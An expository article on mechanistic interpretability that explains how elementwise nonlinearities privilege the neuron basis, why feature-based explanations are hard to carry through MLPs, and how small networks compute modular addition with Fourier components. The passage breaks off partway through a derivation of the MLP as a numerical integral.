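# Nonlinearities and the choice of basis in explanations of neural networks

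## Background: layers, directions and features

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers, and between any two layers the state of the computation is a list of numbers. Training sets the weights of the layers but does not record what these intermediate numbers mean. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the field as the study of a model's internal computations, including its activations and parameters, in relation to its behavior. Much of the field's work describes the intermediate numbers along directions other than individual neurons. Such a description can be short and readable at one point in the network, but the network then applies nonlinear functions to the same numbers, and each function acts in its own coordinates, which may differ from those in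 the description.

### Activations and axes

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for one input. Together they form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per number. A basis is a set of directions that serve as coordinate axes for that space, and the same point has different coordinates in different bases.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and on some input the first outputs 2 and the second outputs 1. If we draw one axis per neuron, the activation vector is the point (2, 1). If we then rotate both axes counterclockwise by 45 degrees and leave the point where it is, its coordinates become (2 + 1)/√2, about 2.12, and (1 − 2)/√2, about −0.71. Nothing in the layer has changed, and anyone who knows the angle can convert one pair of numbers into the other. In any number of dimensions, if the axes are perpendicular and have length one, the coordinate along an axis is the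 dot product of the vector with that axis (multiply matching entries, then add).

The neuron basis is the coordinate system in which a layer applies its activation function, with one axis per neuron. A rotated basis is any other set of perpendicular axes for the same space. Researchers also use "basis" loosely for a set of learned feature directions, which may outnumber the dimensions and need not be perpendicular.

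### Inside a transformer block

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector $h$ of length $d$ for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as a learned embedding of the token, and each block of the network then adds two things to it:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h')).$$

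Attention brings in information from other positions, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. After the last block, a matrix converts $h$ into a score for each possible next token.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so at any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. They also observe that, ignoring normalization, one could rotate the stream and every matrix that reads from or writes to it without changing the model's behavior. The stream therefore has no privileged basis, meaning that neither the architecture nor the training singles out any axes.

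Write $x$ for the normalized vector that enters a layer. Leaving out constant terms, the classic MLP is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x).$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ has one row per neuron, usually several times as many rows as $x$ has entries. The activation function σ is an elementwise nonlinearity, meaning it is applied to each neuron's value separately. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. GELU is a smooth function of similar shape, $z\,\Phi(z)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Without σ, the two matrices would multiply out into a single linear map.

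Many newer models use a gated MLP instead:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,[\,\sigma(Wx) \odot Vx\,],$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each hidden unit is now a product of two numbers that both depend on the input, and the factor σ(Wx) is the gate. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared several choices of σ on a task of filling in missing text, holding parameters and computation equal. The version called SwiGLU, with $\sigma(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, reached a log-perplexity of 1.636 (lower is better), against 1.677 for the plain ReLU layer. Even with σ left out of the gate altogether, which gives a "bilinear" layer, the score was 1.648. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families nevertheless took up SwiGLU, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts.

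Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, has 6,656 residual dimensions and 52 layers, each with 19,968 SwiGLU hidden units (Muse Glimmer team, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, 2026). That makes about a million hidden units, or 156 for each dimension of the residual stream that connects the layers.

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel and add up their outputs. For position $t$, one head computes

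$$\mathrm{head}_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, W_V x_s, \qquad A_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{s' \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_{s'}/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})},$$

with a query $q_t = W_Q x_t$ and a key $k_s = W_K x_s$, both of length $d_{\text{head}}$. The fraction is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. A head thus outputs a weighted average over the current and earlier positions, passed through the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$. Once the weights $A$ are known, everything else in the head is linear in the vectors $x_s$.

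Some current models use this kind of attention in only some of their layers. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes these hybrids as a mainstream design. Qwen3.5 places one full-attention layer after every three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent alternative without softmax weights over tokens. OLMo3 alternates full attention with layers whose softmax covers only a window of recent tokens.

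Normalization keeps the size of the numbers under control. The common form today is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain $g_i$:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j h_j^2}}.$$

Doubling every entry of $h$ leaves the output of RMSNorm unchanged. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and then divides by their standard deviation. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed dropping the subtraction and found that this reduced running time while keeping accuracy comparable. In a typical recent design, such as the one in *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), RMSNorm comes before each of the two additions in a block and once more at the end of the network.

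### Why researchers leave the neuron basis

The obvious way to explain a layer is to interpret each of its neurons, and sometimes this works. Some neurons in vision networks, for example, respond almost only to curves. Neurons in language models are generally harder to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Describing a layer neuron by neuron then produces a list of such mixtures, which is hard to reason with.

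One possible reason a neuron responds to more than one feature is the choice of axes. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features in a plane. If each feature lies along one neuron's axis, each neuron has one meaning. Rotating the two feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, though, and rotating them back recovers both features.

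In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A plane has room for at most two mutually perpendicular directions, so if five features share it, some must overlap, and a measurement along one picks up part of another. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small ReLU networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, each on its own axis. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. High-dimensional spaces have far more room than a plane, because the number of directions that are almost perpendicular to one another can grow exponentially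 with the dimension.

Sparsity makes the overlap tolerable, as a still smaller example from Shi and colleagues shows. Let two features each be 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently, and store both in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. ReLU($h$) recovers $f_1$ and ReLU($-h$) recovers $f_2$ unless both features are active, in which case $h$ is 0 and both appear absent. With $p$ at 1%, that happens on one input in 10,000, and the readout explains about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains only 50%, however rare the features are, so in this example the nonlinearity is part of how the features are represented.

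How much large language models rely on superposition is an open question. Barez and colleagues stress that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, and that methods that look for extra directions can return interpretable ones even where there is no superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a reason why neurons might be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a network has one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive, equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only on the first feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on the first two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favors the neuron that responds to two features. The argument suggests that polysemanticity would be hard to train away, but it gives no reason to return to single neurons as the unit of explanation.

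### Finding other directions

If the neurons are poor axes, the simplest way to choose better ones is with a linear probe. The researcher picks a property, such as whether a sentence is in French, collects activations from labeled examples, and fits a linear classifier to them. The classifier's weight vector is the direction. Probing only finds directions for properties that researchers think to test, and the network may not use a property even if a probe can detect it.

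Singular vectors are computed from the weights alone, without data. Any matrix can be written as a sum, $M = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$, in which the input directions $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions $u_i$. The matrix maps an input along $v_i$ to an output along $u_i$, scaled by $s_i$. Fourier components suit tasks whose inputs are numbers on a cycle, like hours on a clock. For a cycle of length $P$, the activation vector for input $n$ can be written as a sum over frequencies $k$ of terms $c_k \cos(2\pi kn/P) + s_k \sin(2\pi kn/P)$, where the vectors $c_k$ and $s_k$ are directions in activation space.

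For language models the most common tool has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model trained to rewrite an activation vector $a$ as a sum of a few learned directions. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used,

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i(a)\,d_i, \qquad f_i(a) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (a - b) + c_i\big).$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(a)$ is its strength on this input. The encoder vector $w_i$ and the constant $c_i$ determine when the feature switches on. Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. L0 is the average number of features active at once. Bricken and colleagues took a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP and trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors. The run they studied most closely had 4,096 features, many of which were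 much easier to label than the neurons. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of the features recur. This makes any one dictionary of features look more like a usable description of the network than a list of its actual parts.

A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active layer trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. It differs from an SAE, which is trained to reconstruct its own input.

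Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe a feature that illustrates this kind of explanation. It comes from a transcoder for the first MLP of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They took the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and the highest scores went to "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". They concluded that the feature generally fires on Polish surnames, though the label is a loose fit, since "oglu" is a Turkish ending and "chenko" a Ukrainian one. With a dictionary of such features, one can describe the MLP's output at the end of a name like Kowalski with a few labeled terms instead of thousands of neuron values. With invented numbers, the output might be 6 times the Polish-surname direction, plus 1.5 times a direction for the end of a name,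 plus a remainder that no feature accounts for. The full explanation also states how much each feature, at its given strength, raises later features.

Feature-based explanations become harder to give when they have to cross another MLP. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a Polish-surname feature before the MLP helps to activate some feature after it. Dunefsky and colleagues ask whether an English surname would have had the same effect, and whether the Polish-surname feature might be active in other sentences without the later feature being active. The list of features is not enough to answer these questions. A feature direction typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and each neuron's response to the surname signal depends on its other inputs. Because the explanation is in terms of feature directions but the nonlinearities act on individual neurons,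 it is unclear how much of the explanation still holds after the MLP.

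## When a nonlinearity respects a basis

An activation function that works on each neuron separately stays simple in very few coordinate systems, and a short calculation identifies all of them exactly. The difficulty of using other coordinate systems depends on the inputs and on what later layers use.

### The condition

Take a set of perpendicular axes of length one and make them the columns of a matrix $Q$. A vector with coordinates $c$ along these axes has neuron values $Qc$, and multiplying neuron values by $Q^{\top}$ gives the coordinates back. In the new coordinates, the activation function σ becomes

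$$F(c) = Q^{\top}\sigma(Qc).$$

The function σ respects the axes of $Q$ if $F$ acts on each coordinate separately. A feature's strength after the step then depends only on its strength before.

A nonlinearity can respect a rotated basis without commuting with the rotation. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ commutes with a rotation $Q$ if rotating before applying it gives the same result as rotating after, so $\sigma(Qz) = Q\sigma(z)$ for every vector $z$. If we rotate the axes of a two-neuron ReLU layer by 180 degrees, then $Q = -I$ and $F(c) = -\mathrm{ReLU}(-c)$, which keeps negative numbers and replaces positive ones with zero. This function still acts on each coordinate separately, so ReLU respects the reversed axes. But $F$ is not ReLU, so ReLU does not commute with $Q$.

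A function that rescales a vector by an amount depending only on its length commutes with every rotation, because rotation doesn't change length. But the function respects no basis, because each output coordinate depends on all the input coordinates through the length. RMSNorm with a single gain for all coordinates is an example. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah point out in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023) that it is the same operation in any set of perpendicular axes.

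To find the axes that an elementwise function respects, write $z = Qc$ for the neuron values. The chain rule gives the effect of coordinate $k$ on output $j$:

$$\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial c_k} = \sum_i Q_{ij}\,Q_{ik}\,\sigma'(z_i).$$

If σ respects the axes, this sum is zero for every input whenever $j$ and $k$ differ. If we change the value of one neuron $i$ and hold the others fixed, only the $i$-th term can change. When the slope of σ varies, that term will change unless $Q_{ij}Q_{ik} = 0$, so no neuron can contribute to two different axes. ReLU, GELU and every other elementwise function with a varying slope therefore respect the neuron axes, in any order and with either sign, and no other perpendicular axes.

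The same reasoning applies when the axes are not perpendicular, and when the input and output use different sets of axes. The condition does not carry over directly to a dictionary with more features than neurons, because such a dictionary does not give unique coordinates, but features that share a neuron can still affect one another through that neuron.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, loosened the commuting condition. They asked for which invertible matrices $A$ there is a matrix $B$, possibly different from $A$, such that $\sigma(Az) = B\sigma(z)$ for all $z$. For ReLU, $A$ can be any permutation of the neurons combined with a positive rescaling of each, and $B$ equals $A$. For GELU, $A$ can only be a permutation. Doubling the input of GELU multiplies its output by 2.32 when the input is 1 and by 2.05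 when the input is 2, so no fixed $B$ can compensate for the rescaling. Godfrey and colleagues also proved that $A$ must be a permutation times a diagonal matrix for any $\sigma$ that is neither constant nor linear and has a slope at all but finitely many points. This excludes a rotation by 45 degrees.

### Two neurons, worked through

Take two ReLU neurons and two features that lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, $u = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. If $u$ has strength $a$ and $v$ has strength $b$, the neurons receive $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. Applying ReLU and converting back to feature coordinates gives

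$$a' = \tfrac12\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)\big], \qquad b' = \tfrac12\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)\big].$$

With $u$ alone, (1, 0) maps to (1, 0). With $v$ alone, (0, 1) maps to (0.5, 0.5), so half of $v$ has turned into $u$. With both, (1, 1) maps to (1, 1), but the outputs for $u$ and $v$ alone sum to (1.5, 0.5). The interaction term is the joint output minus that sum, (−0.5, 0.5).

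The effect of $v$ on the second neuron's output depends on whether $u$ is present. On its own, $v$ sets the neuron's input to −0.71, which ReLU replaces with zero. When $u$ is also present, it adds 0.71, so the input is exactly zero and ReLU leaves it unchanged. In that case, $v$ lowers the neuron's output by the full 0.71.

The complete rule has four cases, one for each combination of neurons above and below zero:

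| Input | Neurons above zero | Output $(a', b')$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a > \lvert b\rvert$ | both | $(a,\; b)$ |
| $b > \lvert a\rvert$ | first only | $\left(\tfrac{a+b}{2},\; \tfrac{a+b}{2}\right)$ |
| $-b > \lvert a\rvert$ | second only | $\left(\tfrac{a-b}{2},\; \tfrac{b-a}{2}\right)$ |
| $-a > \lvert b\rvert$ | neither | $(0,\; 0)$ |

Each case is short and linear, but determining which one applies requires knowing both strengths. In neuron coordinates, the whole table reduces to applying ReLU once to each coordinate.

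Sparse autoencoders of the kind introduced above give features strengths of zero or more, so the interaction term is always $(-m/2,\, m/2)$, where $m$ is the smaller of the two strengths. Testing $u$ only on inputs without $v$ would suggest that $u$ has no effect on the amount of $v$ in the output. But on an input where $v$ has strength 1, adding one unit of $u$ raises that amount from 0.5 to 1. The same problem arises on a larger scale in the question about surnames, where an effect measured on one sentence might not hold on the next.

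### From representation to computation

The input can still be correctly described as "one unit of $u$ and one unit of $v$". Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, distinguishes modeling a network's representation from modeling its computation. In his view, understandable features that account for the activations are a valid way to describe what the activations contain. That description is not misleading, even though the computation may be hard to follow in the same features. More serious errors can arise when researchers use features to model the computation itself.

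The case against carrying a feature explanation across an activation function then runs as follows:

1. A short list of features can correctly describe an activation vector.
2. The next step applies a nonlinear function to each neuron.
3. The features do not lie along the neuron axes.
4. On the inputs of interest, neurons that several features share move between parts of the function with different slopes, and later layers read those neurons.

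If all four hold, the effect of a feature depends on which other features are present, so in general no list that gives each feature one fixed effect is correct on all the inputs. A longer description that includes the interaction terms would still be correct.

The architecture guarantees the premise about the nonlinear function, at least for a classic MLP. The premise that features lie off the neuron axes comes from observing trained networks, and it has exceptions, such as the curve-detecting neurons in vision models. The argument is most likely to fail at the claim about slopes. In the two-neuron layer, suppose that $a$ is always 3 and $b$ stays between −2 and 2. Both neurons remain above zero, so ReLU leaves both features unchanged, even though neither lies along a neuron axis. If the inputs instead all satisfy $b > |a|$, an extra unit of either $u$ or $v$ adds 0.5 to each output coordinate.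 The features mix, but by fixed amounts that add up, as in any matrix multiplication.

But experiments that measure a feature's effect can move the input out of the harmless region. At $a = 3$, $b = 1$ the layer is the identity, which suggests that $v$ contributes (0, 1) to the output. Deleting $u$ to study $v$ by itself changes the input to (0, 1) and the output to (0.5, 0.5). A smooth function such as GELU has no exact regions of this kind, only approximate ones far from zero, where it is close to linear.

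In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) count a ReLU neuron as used if the value entering it is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. An unused neuron can be deleted or absorbed into the linear maps around it. Suppose two networks solve the same task, and a linear map plus a constant converts the values entering one network's activation functions into those of the other, both at some layer and at the next. Yamins and Nayebi prove that each used neuron of the first network must then match a single neuron of the second, up to a rescaling. If the two networks' axes didn't line up, the nonlinearity would bend their representations in different places, and no such map could convert one into the other afterwards.

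The theorem's guarantee for a whole layer depends on how difficult the task is. If solving the task requires at least $m$ used neurons in a layer of $d$, the theorem ensures a match for at least a fraction $m/d$ of the layer's neurons. Some evidence suggests that real networks use their neurons. Yamins and Nayebi cite an earlier comparison of image classifiers that resembled AlexNet and differed only in their random starting points. Linear maps matched the networks closely before each activation function and much less well after it. If the neurons had stayed on one side of zero, the match would have remained good after the activation function. The comparison does not cover language models, where the share of neurons used on a given set of inputs may be quite different.

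### Privileged bases

The architecture gives the residual stream no privileged basis, but it does privilege the neuron basis inside an MLP, because the nonlinearity σ acts on each neuron separately. The neuron axes may therefore carry special meaning, though features need not line up with them. For example, the polysemantic neuron that Bricken and colleagues described belonged to a privileged basis.

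Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested whether a network's performance depends on its neuron axes in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*. They used a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 92% accuracy. They applied a random rotation to the values entering the first layer's activation function, froze that layer and retrained the rest, then repeated this for each later layer in turn. Without nonlinearities, the next layer could learn the inverse rotation and keep the same accuracy. In the real network, retraining did not recover the accuracy, and error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random weights.

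In an earlier experiment that serves as a control, Godfrey and colleagues transformed one layer of a similar network, either with a random rotation or with a permutation and positive rescaling, and again retrained the later layers. The permuted and rescaled networks lost much less accuracy than the rotated ones. So rotation reduces accuracy mainly because it turns the axes away from the neurons, not just because it changes the layer.

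A network can depend on its neuron axes even if no single set of axes is correct. Brown and colleagues also compared networks trained from different random weights, looking for the best one-to-one matching of their neurons. The correlation between matched neurons hardly changed as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. Except in the narrowest networks, it was lower than the correlation between matched neurons in two untrained networks. This fits poorly with the title claim of *Contravariance Theory*, that hard tasks force networks into strong alignment, but it does not contradict the theorems. They apply only to networks that are already linearly equivalent or that are minimal, with no redundant neurons, and wide networks in practice may be neither.

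Whether the neuron axes are also easier to interpret is a separate question. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared the image areas where a unit was most active with areas that people had labeled as showing particular objects, parts, materials, textures or colors. If the overlap was large enough, they counted the unit as a detector for that concept. They tested the 256 units of a late layer in AlexNet, an image classifier they had trained to recognize scenes. After they applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, the layer detected 80% fewer distinct concepts. The number fell gradually as the rotation grew. The rotation destroyed no information, since a later layer could undo it exactly. They concluded that interpretability and the power to discriminate between images are different properties.

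Godfrey and colleagues traced the effect to the activation function. In a standard ResNet-50, another image classifier, a ReLU follows each addition to the residual stream, and rotating that ReLU's output reduced the number of interpretable units. When they trained a version without this ReLU, rotation made no difference. Rotation increased the number of interpretable units in ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function at that point. However, both of these models had far fewer interpretable units than the standard ResNet-50 in any basis.

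All these rotations were random, so the results show only that neurons are better than arbitrary directions. Learned directions could be better still, as Bricken and colleagues found in their one-layer language model.

The residual stream is a harder case, because its axes should have no special role. Yet in large transformers a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues studied this in a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual dimensions. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the dimensions exceeded 6 in magnitude at least once. They used kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, as a more general test. If features pointed in random directions, the entries of an activation vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and it fell to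 almost exactly 3 after they randomly rotated the activations.

Elhage and colleagues then eliminated possible causes. Replacing LayerNorm with the single-gain version of RMSNorm did not remove the outliers. Rotating the finished model barely changed its loss, which was evidence against rounding error as the cause. They also trained a model with a fixed rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original, and the outliers appeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed, while the stream itself had a kurtosis of about 3. The main remaining candidate was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales each weight's update separately and so gives the weights' own coordinates a special role. They only tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, but later experiments with a model of 12 million parameters strongly support that explanation. The kurtosis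 rose to more than 100 above the normal value with Adam but stayed close to the normal value throughout training with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which favors no particular axes. Training without Adam took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

The architecture therefore gives the residual stream no privileged basis, but in trained models the stream often has one. The outliers do not show that individual coordinates of the stream represent meaningful features. They also give no reason to expect problems like the two-neuron one in the stream, because the layers still read from it through matrices.

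### Why only linear changes of axes

Curved axes can simplify the awkward rules that straight axes sometimes give after a nonlinearity, yet reveal nothing about the layer. For example, leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small number such as 0.1 instead of replacing them with zero, so it can be undone. Suppose a researcher defines the coordinates of the layer's output by first undoing the leaky ReLU and then measuring along $u$ and $v$. Both features then always pass through unchanged, and the interaction term disappears, but only because all the nonlinearity has moved into the definition of the coordinates.

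In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a far more general result of this kind about causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The researcher uses an invertible map to convert each layer's activations into new coordinates, and assigns some of these to each intermediate variable of the algorithm. The researcher then runs the network on one input, replaces a variable's coordinates with those from another input, converts back to activations and lets the network finish. The score is the share of cases in which the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. Most researchers allow only linear maps, usually rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

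Without the restriction, Sutter and colleagues show, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so the network loses no information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
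- The network solves the task.

The assumption about lost information is the strongest, although there is a proof that it almost surely holds for transformers with random initial weights and exact arithmetic. The theorem also establishes only that a map exists. Experiments are needed to determine whether it can be found from limited data.

Sutter and colleagues tried it with Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names recur and then picks the name. With an eight-layer invertible network as the nonlinear map, the largest model they tested matched the algorithm almost perfectly, both before training and at every stage of it. The theorem does not guarantee the match before training, because models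 with random weights cannot do the task. With linear maps, the match was close to perfect only after full training, and the score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

In a second task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, both equal or both unequal. Linear maps matched the algorithm's variables much better in the early layers than in the third. Nonlinear maps matched them almost perfectly in every layer, so their scores could not show where the network represented the variables. Even an exact match under interventions does not show where each variable is located, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also notes.

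These results show that the maps need some restriction, but not that they should be linear. Sutter and colleagues say that their intuition favors linear maps but that they cannot justify it formally. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant features linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. One of their experiments suggests also testing whether a map generalizes to new names, since the nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names that had not occurred in the training sentences.

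Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, base their reply on this kind of generalization. They accept that the network implements every such algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives perfect control over the network in principle. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs, and a map can hardly do that if it relies on structures foreign to how the network works. They add that earlier work on the task with pairs found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but that rotating the layer was enough to find a match. They expect the right restriction on maps to differ between systems and tasks, and they do not claim to have derived linearity.

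The transformer architecture partly justifies describing the residual stream in learned directions. Each neuron and attention head receives the normalized residual stream through a matrix, so the next layer can access a property that lies along a direction in one step, unlike a property that only an eight-layer network can extract. The same standard favors the neuron axes for describing the activation function, because σ acts along those axes. A researcher who uses learned directions for the residual stream therefore still needs a separate account of what the MLP does with them.

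## ReLU and Fourier components: the case of modular addition

Modular addition is addition on a cycle, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. For a modulus $p$, a network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and outputs a score, or logit, for each possible answer $c$. There are only $p^2$ inputs, so researchers can check an explanation on all of them. Small networks trained on this task often represent numbers by sines and cosines, which are Fourier components, along directions that do not line up with the neurons. The MLP still applies ReLU to each neuron, and the neurons cross zero on many inputs. The task therefore meets all four conditions under which a feature explanation should be hard to extend through an activation function.

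### The clock and the pizza

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 113. (Grokking is a sudden improvement on unseen inputs long after a network has memorized its training examples.) Write $\omega = 2\pi k/p$ for the angle that one step covers at frequency $k$. According to their explanation, the embedding turns $a$ into $\cos\omega a$ and $\sin\omega a$, and does the same for $b$. The attention and MLP layers then combine these into

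$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\sin\omega b, \qquad \sin\omega(a+b) = \sin\omega a\cos\omega b + \cos\omega a\sin\omega b.$$

Finally, the output matrices compute $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is the right answer. One frequency would not separate the answers well. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network adds the cosines for five frequencies, which are all close to 1 only at the right answer.

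The evidence for this account is strong. Nanda and colleagues found that the logits depend almost entirely on ten directions, two per frequency, in the 512-dimensional space of neuron activations. The predicted sine or cosine of $\omega(a+b)$ accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations along each direction. Keeping only these ten directions halved the network's loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.73).

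Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the clock and found a second one. They trained networks modulo 59 with all attention weights held constant, so that $a$ and $b$ reach the MLP only as a sum. Averaging two points on a circle gives their midpoint:

$$\cos\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

On a 12-hour clock, 10 lies at 300 degrees and 3 at 90 degrees. Their midpoint lies 0.26 from the center in the direction of 15 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1. The MLP's job is thus to double an angle. The resulting logit is

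$$\Big|\cos\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos\omega(a+b-c).$$

The first factor is the weak point of this method, which Zhong and colleagues called the pizza. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both have their midpoint at the center of the clock face, so the network cannot distinguish them, though their sums differ. Using several frequencies helps, because pairs that are opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another. When they kept only one circle of a network's embedding, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula for 75%. The network got 33% of answers right with one circle and 91% with three.

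Some networks fit neither description. When the researchers trained one-layer transformers with varying amounts of attention, only 34% of those that solved the task had embeddings that formed clean circles. For networks of two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the Fourier explanation as given here does not cover them.

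### What the Fourier explanation left open

A linear layer cannot double an angle $s$ given as $\cos s$ and $\sin s$, because one of the required outputs, $\sin 2s = 2\sin s\cos s$, depends on the product of the two inputs. The network therefore needs to compute the kind of interaction term that complicated the two-neuron layer in the previous section, and it has to do so using ReLU, without multiplying the inputs together.

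Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' outputs contain the products. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variance, and replacing these neurons with the polynomials raised the loss by only 3%. These results don't explain how ReLU produces the outputs.

Zhong and colleagues came closer to an explanation. They observed that $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$ (the two never differ by more than 0.17), and that ReLU can produce absolute values, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. In one trained network, they also listed the weights of the 44 neurons for one frequency, plotted the neurons' combined output for every angle, and found that it closely followed a cosine of the doubled angle. But the weights looked irregular, and the plot didn't show why the outputs should add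 up to a cosine.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* that earlier work had treated the MLP as a black box, describing it by listing its outputs for all inputs. This criticism is somewhat harsh when applied to the absolute-value construction, but fair when applied to accounts of the trained weights.

### The MLP as a numerical integral

Yip and colleagues studied the pizza setting, using a one-layer network with $p = 59$, 512 ReLU neurons, and attention weights fixed at one half, which leaves ReLU as the only nonlinearity. The path around the MLP contributes little, so the logit for $c$ is approximately the sum over neurons of each neuron's ReLU output times its output weight for $c$. They trained 151 such networks from different random seeds, all to 100% accuracy, and analyzed one in detail, which used frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

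They wrote each neuron's input and output weights as waves, with a size and a phase at each frequency. For most neurons, a single frequency accounted for more than 96% of the variance in the input and more than 98% in the output weights. The input and output frequencies were almost always the same, so the neurons fell into four groups by frequency. Within a group, the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase, and the input phases were spread roughly evenly around the circle.

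Let $s = \omega(a+b)/2$ be the angle to be doubled, and let $\phi_i$ be the input phase of neuron $i$. Leaving aside the factor $|\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}|$, which is the same for every neuron in the group, the group adds

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(s+\phi_i)]\,\cos(\omega c + 2\phi_i)$$

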